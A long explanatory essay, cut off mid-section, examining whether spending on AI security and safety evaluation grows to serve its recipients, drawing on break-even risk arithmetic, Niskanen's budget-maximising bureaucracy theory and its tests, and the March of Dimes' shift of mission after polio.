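# Do AI security and safety-evaluation budgets grow to sustain themselves?

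## What it means for a safety budget to serve itself

Governments, companies and donors spend money to guard against dangers such as terrorism, crime, computer intrusion and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). An old complaint is that a body paid to guard against a danger comes to depend on that danger for its funding. Its staff and contractors have a reason to keep the threat looking large, and its budget grows larger than the risk justifies or outlasts it. One popular form of the complaint is the phrase "self-licking ice cream cone". The online dictionary entry *self-licking ice cream cone*, from A Way with Words, traces the phrase to a Philadelphia newspaper of March 1992, which applied it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme.

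Critics now say much the same about spending on AI security, enforcement of AI rules and tests of AI models. They may be right about only some of these budgets. A threat can also grow without a matching increase in the money spent on it.

### What the money buys, and who pays

AI security means defending computer networks, infrastructure and public health against attacks that AI makes easier, and protecting AI systems from theft and misuse. Safety evaluation means testing AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Enforcement means making companies follow the rules by demanding documents, investigating and imposing fines, which is a regulator's job.

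A British package of October 2026 illustrates the mixture. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at around £600 million. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, £60 million for AI-driven cyber defences, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests models. Of the £415 million listed, less than a third goes to safety evaluation and none appears to go to enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, offered up to £200 million more in credits for using their models.

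A body's sponsor is whoever grants its budget, such as a legislature, a ministry, a donor or a company board. Taxpayers fund public AI security and most enforcement, while companies buy their own cyber defences. There is less to enforce than the amount of debate suggests, because most frameworks for managing AI risk are still voluntary, as Wallsten (2026) points out in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*. Safety evaluation has the most varied sponsors. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a British government department. Developers also test their own models, and outside evaluators may be funded by donations or by fees from the developers they examine. The arrangement in which a company pays its own examiner is called auditee-pays.

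A single figure for "AI safety spending" can obscure what the money pays for, because "AI safety" has several meanings. Wallsten counts at least four: research on making AI systems pursue the intended goals, tests for dangerous capabilities, reliability engineering, and the design of institutions to govern AI. People who disagree about whether the budget is too large may therefore be thinking of different budgets.

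### Three claims in one

A budget is threat-tracking if it rises and falls with the expected harm it exists to reduce, which is the likelihood of the danger multiplied by the damage it would do. Growth is self-serving if the recipients' interests cause it, rather than the risk or public demand. A budget's size alone therefore doesn't show whether its growth was self-serving. Panicked voters can make a budget far too large while its recipients do nothing except accept the money, and recipients can lobby hard for a sum that the risk fully justifies.

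The complaint contains three claims. The most familiar is that spending grows beyond the risk. Maor's *Policy Bubbles* (2014) defines a policy bubble as an overreaction, real or perceived, that positive feedback reinforces over an extended period. A later article, *Towards a theory of policy bubbles*, contrasts bubbles with the more common kind of overreaction, which does not sustain itself. For example, a government that buys too many scanners in one bad year wastes money once, and the waste sustains itself only if there is feedback. In Maor's account, that feedback comes mainly from herding, in which people follow one another, so a bubble can grow without any pressure from the recipients of the spending.

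It is a separate claim that a budget survives after the risk has faded. The budget need not survive in full. In a ratchet, spending rises after a shock and then falls back only part of the way. Survival is hard to interpret because public concern can outlast the risk too. In 1972 the FBI opened 65,000 new files in its search for communists in the United States, though Mueller (2023), in *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state*, thinks there was very little to find. This looks like an agency sustaining itself, but about 40 per cent of Americans had thought domestic communists a great or very great danger in 1954, and 30 per cent were still concerned in the mid-1970s, by which time the press had dropped the subject.

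Another form is mission drift, in which an organization moves to new tasks while its original task shrinks or ends. Total spending may stay flat, and the new tasks may be worth doing. For example, a ministry might set up a unit to test chatbots for bomb recipes, and the unit might end up advising on software purchases. That unit has drifted even if its advice is excellent. The problem is that the sponsor approved the money for one purpose and is now funding another, often without making a new decision.

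None of these implies the others. A budget can grow larger than needed and then collapse, and a budget of the right size can continue for twenty years after its purpose has ended.

### Why did the budget go up?

If a protective budget doubles, the simplest explanation is that the threat grew, and a budget that tracks the threat should grow with it.

Another explanation is that voters and politicians demanded action after a shock. Mueller argues that officials respond to public fear more than they create it. His best evidence is a recurring poll question on the most important problem facing the United States. The share answering "terrorism" rose from zero on the day before the attacks of September 11, 2001 to 46 per cent on the day after, too quickly for any agency to have engineered the change. The share of people worried about becoming a victim of terrorism then stayed at around 40 per cent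 from the end of 2001 to 2021, although officials and the media grew less alarmist over those years.

Public demand does not reliably raise protective budgets, though. Using American election returns and disaster spending, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness beforehand. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 of later damage, which implies that governments greatly underspend on it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, disputes this view of voters and reports that they care more about preparedness than legislators assume. If that is right, politicians underspend because they misread voters.

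The remaining explanation is that the recipients pushed for the money. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that learning about security threats is expensive, so most information about them comes from the government bodies that provide security or from analysts tied to them. Ordinary taxpayers lose only a little from each unnecessary programme and have no reason to study it, while people whose livelihoods depend on it have every reason to defend it. These people still have that incentive after the threat fades, and the chapter suggests that they may even exaggerate more as it recedes, because their position is then in danger.

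This reasoning does not always imply overspending. According to the same chapter, governments can be expected to do little when the costs of a response would fall on a few and its benefits would be spread thinly. In AI, this should distinguish cyber defence contracts from rules that make developers delay dangerous models, though critics tend to lump them together. A cyber defence contract has a supplier who will lobby for it. Because a delay rule puts its costs on a handful of rich companies and benefits everybody, governments are more likely to neglect such a rule than to overdo it.

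Each of these explanations would produce a rising total, so a rising total is not evidence for one over the others. In the case of the British package, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been behind security incidents during testing, which fits a growing threat. It also reported mounting pressure on governments to act, which fits public demand. The money goes to an institute that publishes findings on how capable the models are, and two developers supply part of the package in kind, which is at least compatible with a push from those who gain. All three explanations can be true together, and separating them requires evidence of how large the risk was, what happened to the money later, what it paid for and who supplied the estimate of the danger.

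### The break-even test

Whether spending exceeds the risk is partly a matter of arithmetic. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, write the yearly benefit of a security measure as a product of three terms:

benefit = p × L × r

Here p is the probability, or the expected number, of successful attacks in a year if the measure did not exist; L is the loss from one such attack; and r is the share of the risk that the measure removes. The measure is worth its yearly cost C if p × L × r is at least C. Often nobody knows p. The break-even test therefore turns the formula round and finds how many attacks a year the measure would have to face in order to pay for itself:

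break-even p = C ÷ (L × r)

A hypothetical port spends £2 million a year protecting its control systems. A successful attack would cost it £50 million, and the protection removes 40 per cent of the risk. The spending breaks even if an unprotected port would suffer 2 ÷ (50 × 0.4) = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If the port's engineers estimate one every forty years instead, the protection saves an expected £500,000 a year, a quarter of what it costs.

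If the port doubles its budget to £4 million and this raises the share of risk removed from 40 to 50 per cent, the whole budget breaks even at 0.16 attacks a year, or one in a little over six years. But the extra £2 million removes only another 10 per cent of the risk, so on its own it breaks even at 2 ÷ (50 × 0.1) = 0.4 attacks a year, or one every two and a half years. A claim about growth has to be tested on the increase, because the first pounds usually buy the most protection. Mueller and Stewart do this for American homeland security and conclude that the increase after 2001 would have had to stop 1,667 attacks of $100 million each every year.

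The test is useful when the numbers are poor. Sunstein (2024) recommends it to regulators who cannot fully quantify costs and benefits. They should quantify what they can, admit what they cannot, and work out what the unknown quantity would have to be for the benefits to justify the costs. Such cases are common in security. In a passage quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House budget office leaves almost all homeland security rules out of its yearly tally of regulatory benefits because both the likelihood and the severity of a future attack are "conjectural". A sponsor can use a break-even figure to see what it would have to believe about an attack to justify the spending, even though the risk remains conjectural.

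A large enough potential loss can justify almost any spending. If the port's worst case were £50 billion instead of £50 million, its original £2 million would break even at one attack in ten thousand years. This is a serious problem for AI, where some of the feared losses include human extinction and nobody agrees on the probabilities. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who claim no special knowledge of AI, calls for close scrutiny of the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking estimates of it. Mueller and Stewart make a related point that someone who fears nuclear terrorism should spend on preventing it, not cite it to support protection in general. In the formula, L and r have to refer to the same event, so the value of preventing extinction can count towards a password audit only if the audit makes extinction less likely.

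### A year without attacks

On October 22, 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Eastern Eye later reported no successful use of the flaws. The shutdowns may have worked, or perhaps nobody was about to attack, and the lack of reported attacks fits both explanations. This is the main difficulty in finding evidence for any protective budget.

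A run of quiet years, however long, would not show whether the protection works. One danger might produce an attack every year without protection, with the protection stopping 95 per cent of them. Another might produce an attack only every twenty years, with the protection stopping none. Both leave an expected 0.05 attacks a year, so in either case the chance of a quiet year is about 95 per cent, and the chance of ten in a row is about 61 per cent. Yet with £50 million at stake in each attack, the protection would be worth £47.5 million a year to the port in the first case and nothing in the second.

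In the argument over American counterterrorism, for example, the journalist Peter Bergen credits defensive measures for the low death toll since 2001, while the security specialist Bruce Schneier thinks there is not much of a threat to defend against. Mueller compares the two views and sides with Schneier. Besides the low death toll, he notes that the authorities broke up more than 100 plots, that most of the plotters seem to have lacked the ability to do much damage, and that a great many targets remained unprotected. This is the right sort of evidence, but it isn't conclusive, and Mueller and Stewart themselves allow that relaxing the measures might increase the hazard.

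Politics makes the ambiguity worse. The journalist James Fallows, whom they quote, observed that a politician who backs more security can never be proven wrong, because people can take the absence of an attack as proof that the measures worked and an attack as proof that they did not go far enough. A politician who wants to spend less can never be proven right, and will be blamed for any later attack.

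Safety evaluation partly avoids this problem, because testers can measure what a model can do without waiting for anyone to do it. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. This is some evidence of how fast dangerous ability spreads, but estimating p requires knowing how often people will use it.

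### Four tests

No single observation settles whether a budget serves itself, but four questions narrow it down.

1. Does spending exceed what the risk justifies? The break-even test, applied to the increase, gives the answer in the form of a rate of attacks that one can compare with the best independent estimates. A failure shows excess without showing who caused it. The test also works in the other direction: if a measure would pay for itself at a rate well below any credible estimate and still goes unfunded, the budget is too small.

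2. Does it fall when the threat falls? To answer this one needs a measure of the threat that does not come from the budget's defenders, and some reason to think that the spending did not itself cause the fall. Cuts deserve the same suspicion as growth. The American government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, as Wallsten notes, and a self-sustaining bureaucracy ought to have been harder to kill.

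3. Do new tasks replace finished ones? Drift counts as evidence of self-serving growth mainly when the body went looking for the new work in order to keep its budget. If the sponsor would have paid somebody to do the work anyway, the body may just have been the convenient place for it.

4. Does the threat estimate, the stated judgement of how large or likely the danger is, come from those who gain by it? This bears on how far to trust an estimate. It cannot show that the estimate is wrong, since the people who work on a danger are often both the best informed about it and the best paid to worry.

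People already argue bitterly over where estimates of the threat from AI come from. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists defer to insiders and ignore critics. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. The survey is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products, but weaker evidence on the size of any particular budget, because a researcher can sincerely believe in a danger and still overrate the programme that employs him. Those who allege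 a "doomer industrial complex" have interests too, and people can also gain from an estimate that the danger is small. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accepts that well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but he finds that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to keep AI unregulated are amplifying the attacks on those groups.

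## The theory of the budget-seeking agency and its tests

The best-known theory of why agencies grow too large comes from William Niskanen, an economist who had worked for the US Defense Department. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of an agency tries to get the largest budget he can, because pay, power, reputation, patronage and ease of management all tend to rise with the budget. He thought even officials who cared mainly about serving the public would want a larger budget.

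An agency also sells its work as a package, whereas a shop sells by the unit. A defence ministry, for example, offers a year of defence for a year's budget, and the sponsor can only accept or refuse the whole offer. In the fuller version of the theory, which Niskanen published as a book in 1971, only the agency knows what its work costs, while the sponsor reveals how much it would pay for any amount of that work. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, found it odd that a sponsor would reveal this, but the assumption keeps the theory simple enough to work through with numbers.

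### An all-or-nothing offer

Suppose that a hypothetical agency supplies teams that inspect ports. Each team costs £60,000 a year, and the sponsor values Q teams, in thousands of pounds, at

benefit = 100Q − Q²

The first team is worth £99,000 to the sponsor, and each further team is worth £2,000 less than the one before. The twentieth is worth £61,000 and the twenty-first £59,000, so a sponsor that knew each team cost £60,000 would fund 20. It would pay £1.2 million for protection it values at £1.6 million.

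The head of the agency instead wants the largest number of teams whose full cost the sponsor would still accept, which is where 100Q − Q² = 60Q. That gives 40 teams and a budget of £2.4 million, twice the best budget. The sponsor values 40 teams at exactly £2.4 million, so it has no reason to refuse if the only alternative is no inspection. It could ask for a quote for 20 teams, but the economist David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* how the agency gets round this. It exaggerates the cost of every smaller number of teams until the stated cost exceeds what those teams are worth to the sponsor.

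Everyone in this agency is working and it has not overpaid for anything, so a cost-effectiveness analysis would show no waste, as Niskanen pointed out. The excess is in the number of teams, since the fortieth costs £60,000 and is worth £21,000. The whole budget would narrowly pass a break-even test, but the increase from twenty teams to forty would fail badly, because it costs £1.2 million and adds only £800,000 of protection.

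Now suppose a team costs £40,000. The best number of teams is 30, and the sponsor would accept the full cost of up to 60. But the total value peaks at 50 teams, and each extra team reduces it. The agency therefore stops at 50 and receives £2.5 million for work that costs £2 million. It can spend the £500,000 of slack on surplus staff or comfortable offices. Niskanen expected new agencies to watch their costs, and older ones or those facing a rapid rise in demand to neglect them.

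If a scare raises the sponsor's valuation to 110Q − Q² and teams still cost £60,000 each, the best number of teams rises from 20 to 25 and the agency's number from 40 to 50. The budget grows by £600,000 where £300,000 would have been enough. If the valuation instead falls to 90Q − Q², the agency shrinks from 40 teams to 30 and loses £600,000. The budget is always twice what it should be, but it falls as well as rises with the threat. Niskanen's model therefore supports the complaint that budgets exceed the risk, but it contains no mechanism that keeps them high after the threat falls. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, similarly calls it a theory of the level of spending and not of its growth.

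The theory explains self-serving growth only if it also includes persuasion. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time promoting their agency's work, for instance by citing military "requirements" that the country must meet regardless of cost. He thought suppliers with specialised staff or equipment would help them, because those suppliers earn more when the agency is large.

The doubling also depends on the fallback, the budget the agency gets if the sponsor refuses its offer. Miller and Moe think the most realistic case of an all-or-nothing offer is a local school board that puts a tax proposal to the voters. Conybeare reports research on such offers in which spending rises above the competitive level, particularly when the fallback is less than the typical voter wants. For many agencies, the fallback is last year's budget, not zero. If a refusal leaves the port agency with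 20 teams at £1.2 million, the sponsor already has the best deal available and will reject any larger offer. But if last year's budget was £2.4 million, a refusal leaves the excess in place, unless the sponsor can propose a cut itself.

### Wanting slack instead of size

Friedman thinks Niskanen made a basic mistake about what officials want, and he illustrates it with two jobs. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has $1 million and doesn't have to do anything. Most people would rather be Bernie, although his budget is a tenth of the size.

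Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had made this objection in 1974. They argued that officials care about the discretionary budget, which is what remains after the agency has paid the minimum cost of its work. Niskanen largely accepted the correction. His former student David Weimer recalls that Niskanen was already troubled by his own result, because in the most common case his agencies produced too much but wasted nothing. In his 1975 restatement, officials pursue income and perks, which depend on both the agency's output and its discretionary budget. Civil service rules forbid officials from taking part of a surplus as pay, as a company manager can, so they enjoy it in other ways, such as not having to push their staff very hard. They also have a reason to hide the surplus, since a sponsor who learned the true cost would offer less next time.

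If the head of the port agency cares only about slack, he picks the number of teams that maximizes the gap between their value to the sponsor and their cost. At £60,000 a team, that number is 20, which is also the best number, and he charges the full £1.6 million that the teams are worth. The overspending falls from £1.2 million to £400,000, and all of it is in the price rather than the number of teams. An auditor who compared costs would catch him, but would have found nothing wrong with the agency that ran 40 teams. Officials who want both size and slack would end up in between.

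### A sponsor who bargains

Miller and Moe kept the assumption that officials seek larger budgets but changed how the sponsor behaves. They argued that the legislature, not the agency, makes the final decision on the budget. In their model, a legislative committee chooses how many units of the agency's output to buy at a flat price per unit.

If the committee reveals how much it would buy at each price, the agency head can name the price that suits him. If the committee keeps this to itself and makes him first state how much he could supply at each price, he can do no better than report his true costs, because he doesn't know whether a lie would raise or lower his budget.

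If a team costs £60,000, the port agency gets 20 teams and £1.2 million whether the committee is secretive or open. If a team costs £40,000, a secretive committee buys the best number, 30, for £1.2 million. The agency quotes an open committee £50,000 per team, so that committee buys 25 and pays £1.25 million. This is the largest budget the agency head can get, and it leaves the ports with five teams too few.

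| Arrangement (budgets in thousands of pounds) | Team costs £60,000 | Team costs £40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the sponsor | 20 teams for 1,200 | 30 teams for 1,200 |
| All-or-nothing offer, official wants the largest budget | 40 teams for 2,400 | 50 teams for 2,500, of which 500 is slack |
| All-or-nothing offer, official wants the most slack | 20 teams for 1,600, of which 400 is slack | 30 teams for 2,100, of which 900 is slack |
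| Price per team, committee reveals what it would buy | 20 teams for 1,200 | 25 teams for 1,250, of which 250 is slack |
| Price per team, committee conceals it | 20 teams for 1,200 | 30 teams for 1,200 |

The official wants a larger budget just as much in the second row as in the last two, but he gets the doubled budget only when he can make the all-or-nothing offer. Replacing him with a private contractor does not necessarily help. In Miller and Moe's model, a profit-seeking monopolist facing the open committee would charge £80,000 for each £60,000 team and supply only 10.

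But committees aren't always representative. Legislators may seek seats on the committee that oversees a service they want, and the committee can then make its own all-or-nothing offer to the rest of the legislature. Miller and Moe divide the legislature into three equal groups that share the cost equally. Suppose the group that most wants the service controls the committee and accounts for two thirds of the demand, while the middle group accounts for the other third. The port agency then again gets its 40 teams, whichever way the committee bargains.

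But the middle group has the deciding vote. If it holds a quarter of the demand instead of a third, it will approve only 15 teams, fewer than the best number, and if it holds a fifth, it will approve none. So a budget can end up too small even though officials, suppliers and the committee all push for more. This is most likely when a danger threatens a few places much more than the rest, as with the towns around the ports. Miller and Moe add that legislators can trade votes to avoid this, but may then approve too large a budget.

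### Officials who would rather have interesting work

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy objected instead to Niskanen's account of the official. *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (Dunleavy, 1985) argues that Niskanen switched between two meanings of "budget" without noticing. The bureau budget is what an agency spends on its own operations and contracts, while the programme budget also includes money it passes on to other public bodies. Niskanen mostly had the bureau budget in mind when he explained why officials want growth, and the programme budget when he explained why the state gets bigger. An official in a department that hands out grants could oversee another billion pounds of them without the department hiring anyone.

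Dunleavy later developed the theory of bureau-shaping, which *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) describes and tests. On this theory, senior officials care most about the status and quality of their work. They like advising ministers on policy and dislike routine management. When they face cuts, they hand the troublesome work to subordinate agencies or contractors and keep a small, prestigious office for themselves, so a shrinking budget may suit them.

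Marsh and colleagues tested this on the Next Steps agencies, which British governments began to create in 1988 to take over executive work from ministries. They interviewed 77 senior officials, 51 of them retired, in a study of four departments. The theory did badly because politicians had played the main part in creating the agencies, some officials enjoyed management, and senior officials ended up doing more of it than before. The sample leaned towards the top grades, but Dunleavy thought these officials were the best placed to reshape their departments.

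The obvious weakness of interviews is that people tidy up their accounts of their motives afterwards. Marsh and colleagues repeat a remark attributed to Milton Friedman, that asking businessmen to explain their decisions is about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. They reasonably reply that spending figures are relevant too, but that one can learn little from them about what officials preferred.

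If Dunleavy is even partly right, self-interest within a safety body could cause it to drift from its mission while its budget stays constant. For example, researchers at an institute that tests AI models might invent clever new tests and neglect the dull work of repeating old ones.

### What the tests found

The first direct test of Niskanen's ideas, in McGuire's *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies* (1981), examined the elasticity of demand for public services, which is the percentage by which the amount people buy falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10 per cent price rise cuts the amount bought by about 5 per cent and increases total spending by about 4.5 per cent. An agency that controlled the price and wanted a larger budget would therefore keep raising the price until the elasticity reached one. If Niskanen is right, researchers should find elasticities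 of one or more. In the port example, the elasticity measured on the average price per team is 1.5 when the agency runs 40 teams and exactly one when it runs 50.

McGuire compared this prediction, and a related one about how many workers agencies employ, with existing research and found support for neither. Conybeare reports that three of the studies in McGuire's survey gave 19 elasticities in total, only six of which were above one.

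This is fairly strong evidence that those agencies did not have the power Niskanen assumed they had. It is weaker evidence about what their heads wanted, because an official can want a bigger budget and fail to get it. It is also little evidence about whether the budgets were right, since voters could have chosen too much on their own. Most of the studies dealt with local governments, where, as McGuire himself suggested, sponsors know more and are more closely involved than they may be with a national agency. Researchers can hardly estimate an elasticity for an intelligence service or a bomb squad, because nobody can say what one unit of safety costs.

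Niskanen's own test, in 1975, was more favourable to his theory. He examined the appropriations of merged agencies and found that some received more together than they would have received apart, which he took as a sign that size gives an agency power. But governments may merge agencies just when they plan to give them more to do.

Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat*, used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the spending preferences of the American public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career officials of the federal government, on 15 programmes. The officials wanted more spending than the public on only two of them, the environment and foreign aid. Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, reported that 47 per cent of the public wanted higher spending on Social Security, the public pension scheme, compared with fewer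 than 10 per cent of the officials. The officials did not favour their own departments either. Those at Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, and thought extra money would be better spent on public schools.

This is hard to reconcile with officials who always want more. But the public is a lenient benchmark, because people tend to support spending when they don't see what it costs. Dolan acknowledged this and noted that officials may also know more about how much the government already spends. An official who wants 5 per cent more when the public wants 10 per cent looks frugal but may still be asking for too much.

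The comparison between an official's own department and the others is the study's stronger evidence, since a general dislike of spending can't explain it. Dunleavy's distinction still matters here, because much of the money in a health programme goes to people outside the department. An official might care little about the programme's total but fight hard for his own office's budget. Officials may also answer a survey differently from how they would speak in a budget meeting.

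Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, studied the heads of American state agencies. Those motivated by a broad public interest, or by accountability and openness, tended to want less growth. Burke also argues that agencies reduce the information gap on which Niskanen's theory depends when they present their budgets and programmes openly, and judges that most tests since 1971 have shown the theory has limited validity.

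Weimer is a little less critical and calls the evidence mixed. For the first twenty years of tests, he points to *The Budget Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, whose chapters include evidence from officials' views of their own careers and an essay on whether the theory applies in Europe. Weimer also explains that the argument is hard to settle because researchers have to assume something about how closely the sponsor supervises the agency before they can say what the theory predicts. If officials want perks as well as budgets, as Niskanen later allowed, it is even harder to say what result would count against the theory.

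### How well the theory fits security work

Niskanen called the Defense Department a "pure" bureau because it exchanges its whole output for a budget and sells nothing by the unit. That description suits most public security agencies. Miller and Moe's remedy, a fixed price per unit, suits them only partly. It can work for equipment. Miller and Moe note that in one dispute over aircraft to support ground troops, the congressional committee knew that a Harrier jet cost $4.6 million and could order as many as it liked. Legislators can count aircraft, guards and tests of AI models, but they can't count the attacks that these prevent. A sponsor could therefore negotiate a low price for each inspection team and still buy twice as many teams as it needs.

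Secrecy requires the largest revision to the theory, and the revision favours the agency. In Niskanen's model, the agency hides its costs, but the sponsor knows how much it values the work. A security agency often supplies the threat estimate too, as military services did with some intelligence estimates, so it can influence that valuation. In the port example, with teams costing £60,000 each, an estimate that raises the sponsor's valuation from 100Q − Q² to 110Q − Q² adds £600,000 a year to the agency's budget, even if nothing at the ports has changed. *The Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, lists gaps in information among the limits on democratic oversight of American defence. It also describes people moving repeatedly between the military and its contractors, which makes the sponsor less likely to hear a second opinion from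 someone without a stake.

However, an agency may know from secret information that a danger is worse than the public believes, and be unable to explain why. A sponsor who discounts every alarming estimate, assuming that officials always exaggerate, will sometimes underfund the agency.

Niskanen's preferred remedy was competition. He wanted legislatures to let agencies take over one another's work and to stop them from dividing it up among themselves. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, applies a similar idea to the American armed services, which laws and customs prevent from competing for many kinds of mission. Wood thinks the usual alternative, more direct oversight, has a mixed record at best. Miller and Moe are less hopeful about competition. In their model, competition between public agencies helps when they face a representative committee but makes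 no difference when the committee has a high demand for the service. A government body that tests AI models has less of a monopoly than an army, because developers and outside evaluators do similar work and a sponsor can compare them.

Niskanen also suggested paying an agency's top staff more if they delivered a given output for a smaller budget. He recognised that this would require better measures of output. Without them, security officials could earn the bonus by protecting people less.

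Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, thinks officials' motives vary with the kind of agency. Some top officials, for example in defence, may supply too much, while others, in areas such as welfare, cut budgets too far or let queues build up. He also describes organisations that attract only people already committed to the mission. Niskanen conceded in 1991 that some officials are zealots for what their agency produces, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency himself. AI safety probably attracts many zealots. They may ask for too much money without wanting comfort or prestige for themselves, and a higher salary elsewhere won't tempt them to keep quiet about a danger.

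Niskanen admitted that his theory would be hardest to test on an agency with no private counterpart, such as the Defense Department, but thought such a test was probably more important. He proposed comparing such an agency with itself at different times, or with agencies that do similar work under another government.

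## Whether organisations outlive the problem they were set up for

Niskanen's model does not explain why an agency would continue after its work is finished. The best-known organisation to have done so is the March of Dimes, an American charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to lead the fight against polio. In 1955 a vaccine that the charity had helped to develop proved effective, and within a few years polio had almost disappeared from the United States. The charity turned to birth defects in 1958, and today it also works to prevent premature birth and infant deaths.

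### The March of Dimes after the vaccine

Polio cases fell from an average of 38,700 a year between 1950 and 1954 to 5,500 in 1957, according to *O'Connor, Basil*, the Lasker Foundation's award citation for the charity's president. Time reported that there were fewer than 1,000 by 1962. A charity that matched its budget to the number of new patients would have shrunk by six sevenths by 1957, before it first mentioned birth defects. But new patients were not its only work. In a January 1960 column in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, Eleanor Roosevelt pointed out that people who had already caught polio would need care for a long time.

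The foundation's budget was arguably too large even before the vaccine. By 1954 it received nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer, as PBS's *Polio Crusade* points out. But its spending removed a very large share of the risk from polio, so it may still have passed a break-even test.

Basil O'Connor, the foundation's president, began looking for another cause early. The March of Dimes' own account says that by 1958 he had been preparing the next move for five years, so he must have started about two years before anyone knew that the vaccine worked. On the day the vaccine's success was announced in April 1955, reporters asked him what the foundation would do next, and he said it was considering mental health. In an interview published by Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker said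 it was a great shame that he chose arthritis and birth defects instead, and that she did not know what had changed his mind. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* reports that the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support after it broadened its mission, then recovered once it had narrowed its work to birth defects.

All this suggests that O'Connor wanted to keep the organisation and needed a purpose for it. The foundation also used opinion polls to guide the change, and polls show what donors will pay for better than they show where the money would do the most good. Yet he can't have needed polio, because he paid for the research that got rid of it, which is the opposite of what the cruder version of the complaint predicts. The donors also knew what they were being asked to support, and many stopped giving when they disliked it, which taxpayers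 can't do when they dislike an agency's new task.

Whether the foundation's new work was a good use of a working organisation depends on what would have happened to the dimes otherwise. If donors would have given them to cancer or heart disease charities, closing the foundation might have done more good. If most people gave because a neighbour knocked on the door, closing it would have ended those donations and broken up a volunteer network that would have been expensive to rebuild. The histories do not show which is true. Self-preservation probably explains why the foundation looked for new work, but that work may still have been worth paying for.

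### Goal displacement

A more worrying change is what sociologists call goal displacement, in which keeping the organisation going, or keeping to its procedures, replaces its purpose. In 1911 Robert Michels argued that the leaders of European socialist parties, above all the German one, had come to care more about preserving the party than about the revolution it was supposed to bring. They had offices, funds and careers to lose, so they grew cautious. In 1940 Robert Merton described a similar process among officials, who learn to follow rules so faithfully that the rules become ends in themselves.

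In these cases the stated purpose stays the same, whereas the March of Dimes announced its new one at a press conference in 1958. David Sills, a sociologist who had studied the foundation in *The Volunteers* (1957), called the open replacement of an achieved goal the succession of goals. His book deals mainly with the foundation's local branches and their members, according to a review, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Volunteers*. One question it raised, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, was what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Unpaid volunteers can be as attached to an organisation as its staff, so people don't always want to keep it going for the sake of a salary.

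Displacement is harder for a sponsor to notice than succession. If smugglers move to another port and an inspectorate keeps writing the same number of reports every year, it has displaced its goal even though its mission statement has not changed. The sponsor can notice this only by comparing the inspectorate's work with the problem, and may rely on the inspectorate for information about both.

Goal displacement isn't inevitable. *Maintaining Goals in a Mutual-Benefit Association* (Hudson, 1978) describes an association that tried to hand each of its programmes over to other organisations. It succeeded often enough that no programme became entrenched and no one group gained control.

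### How many agencies end?

The March of Dimes is famous because it survived, so it can't show how common survival is. Measuring that requires counting organisations, and the two best-known counts give completely different results.

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, compared the American federal organisations that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 group, about 15 per cent, had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997, which is 59 per cent, although Lewis gives 62.

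The gap is wider than it looks, because Lewis observed most of his agencies for much less than fifty years. Across the 6,550 agency-years in his data (an agency-year is one agency observed for one year), about 3.8 per cent of agencies ended in a typical year. Kaufman's figure works out at about 0.3 per cent a year. At Lewis's average rate, 14 per cent of agencies would be left after fifty years, compared with Kaufman's 85 per cent.

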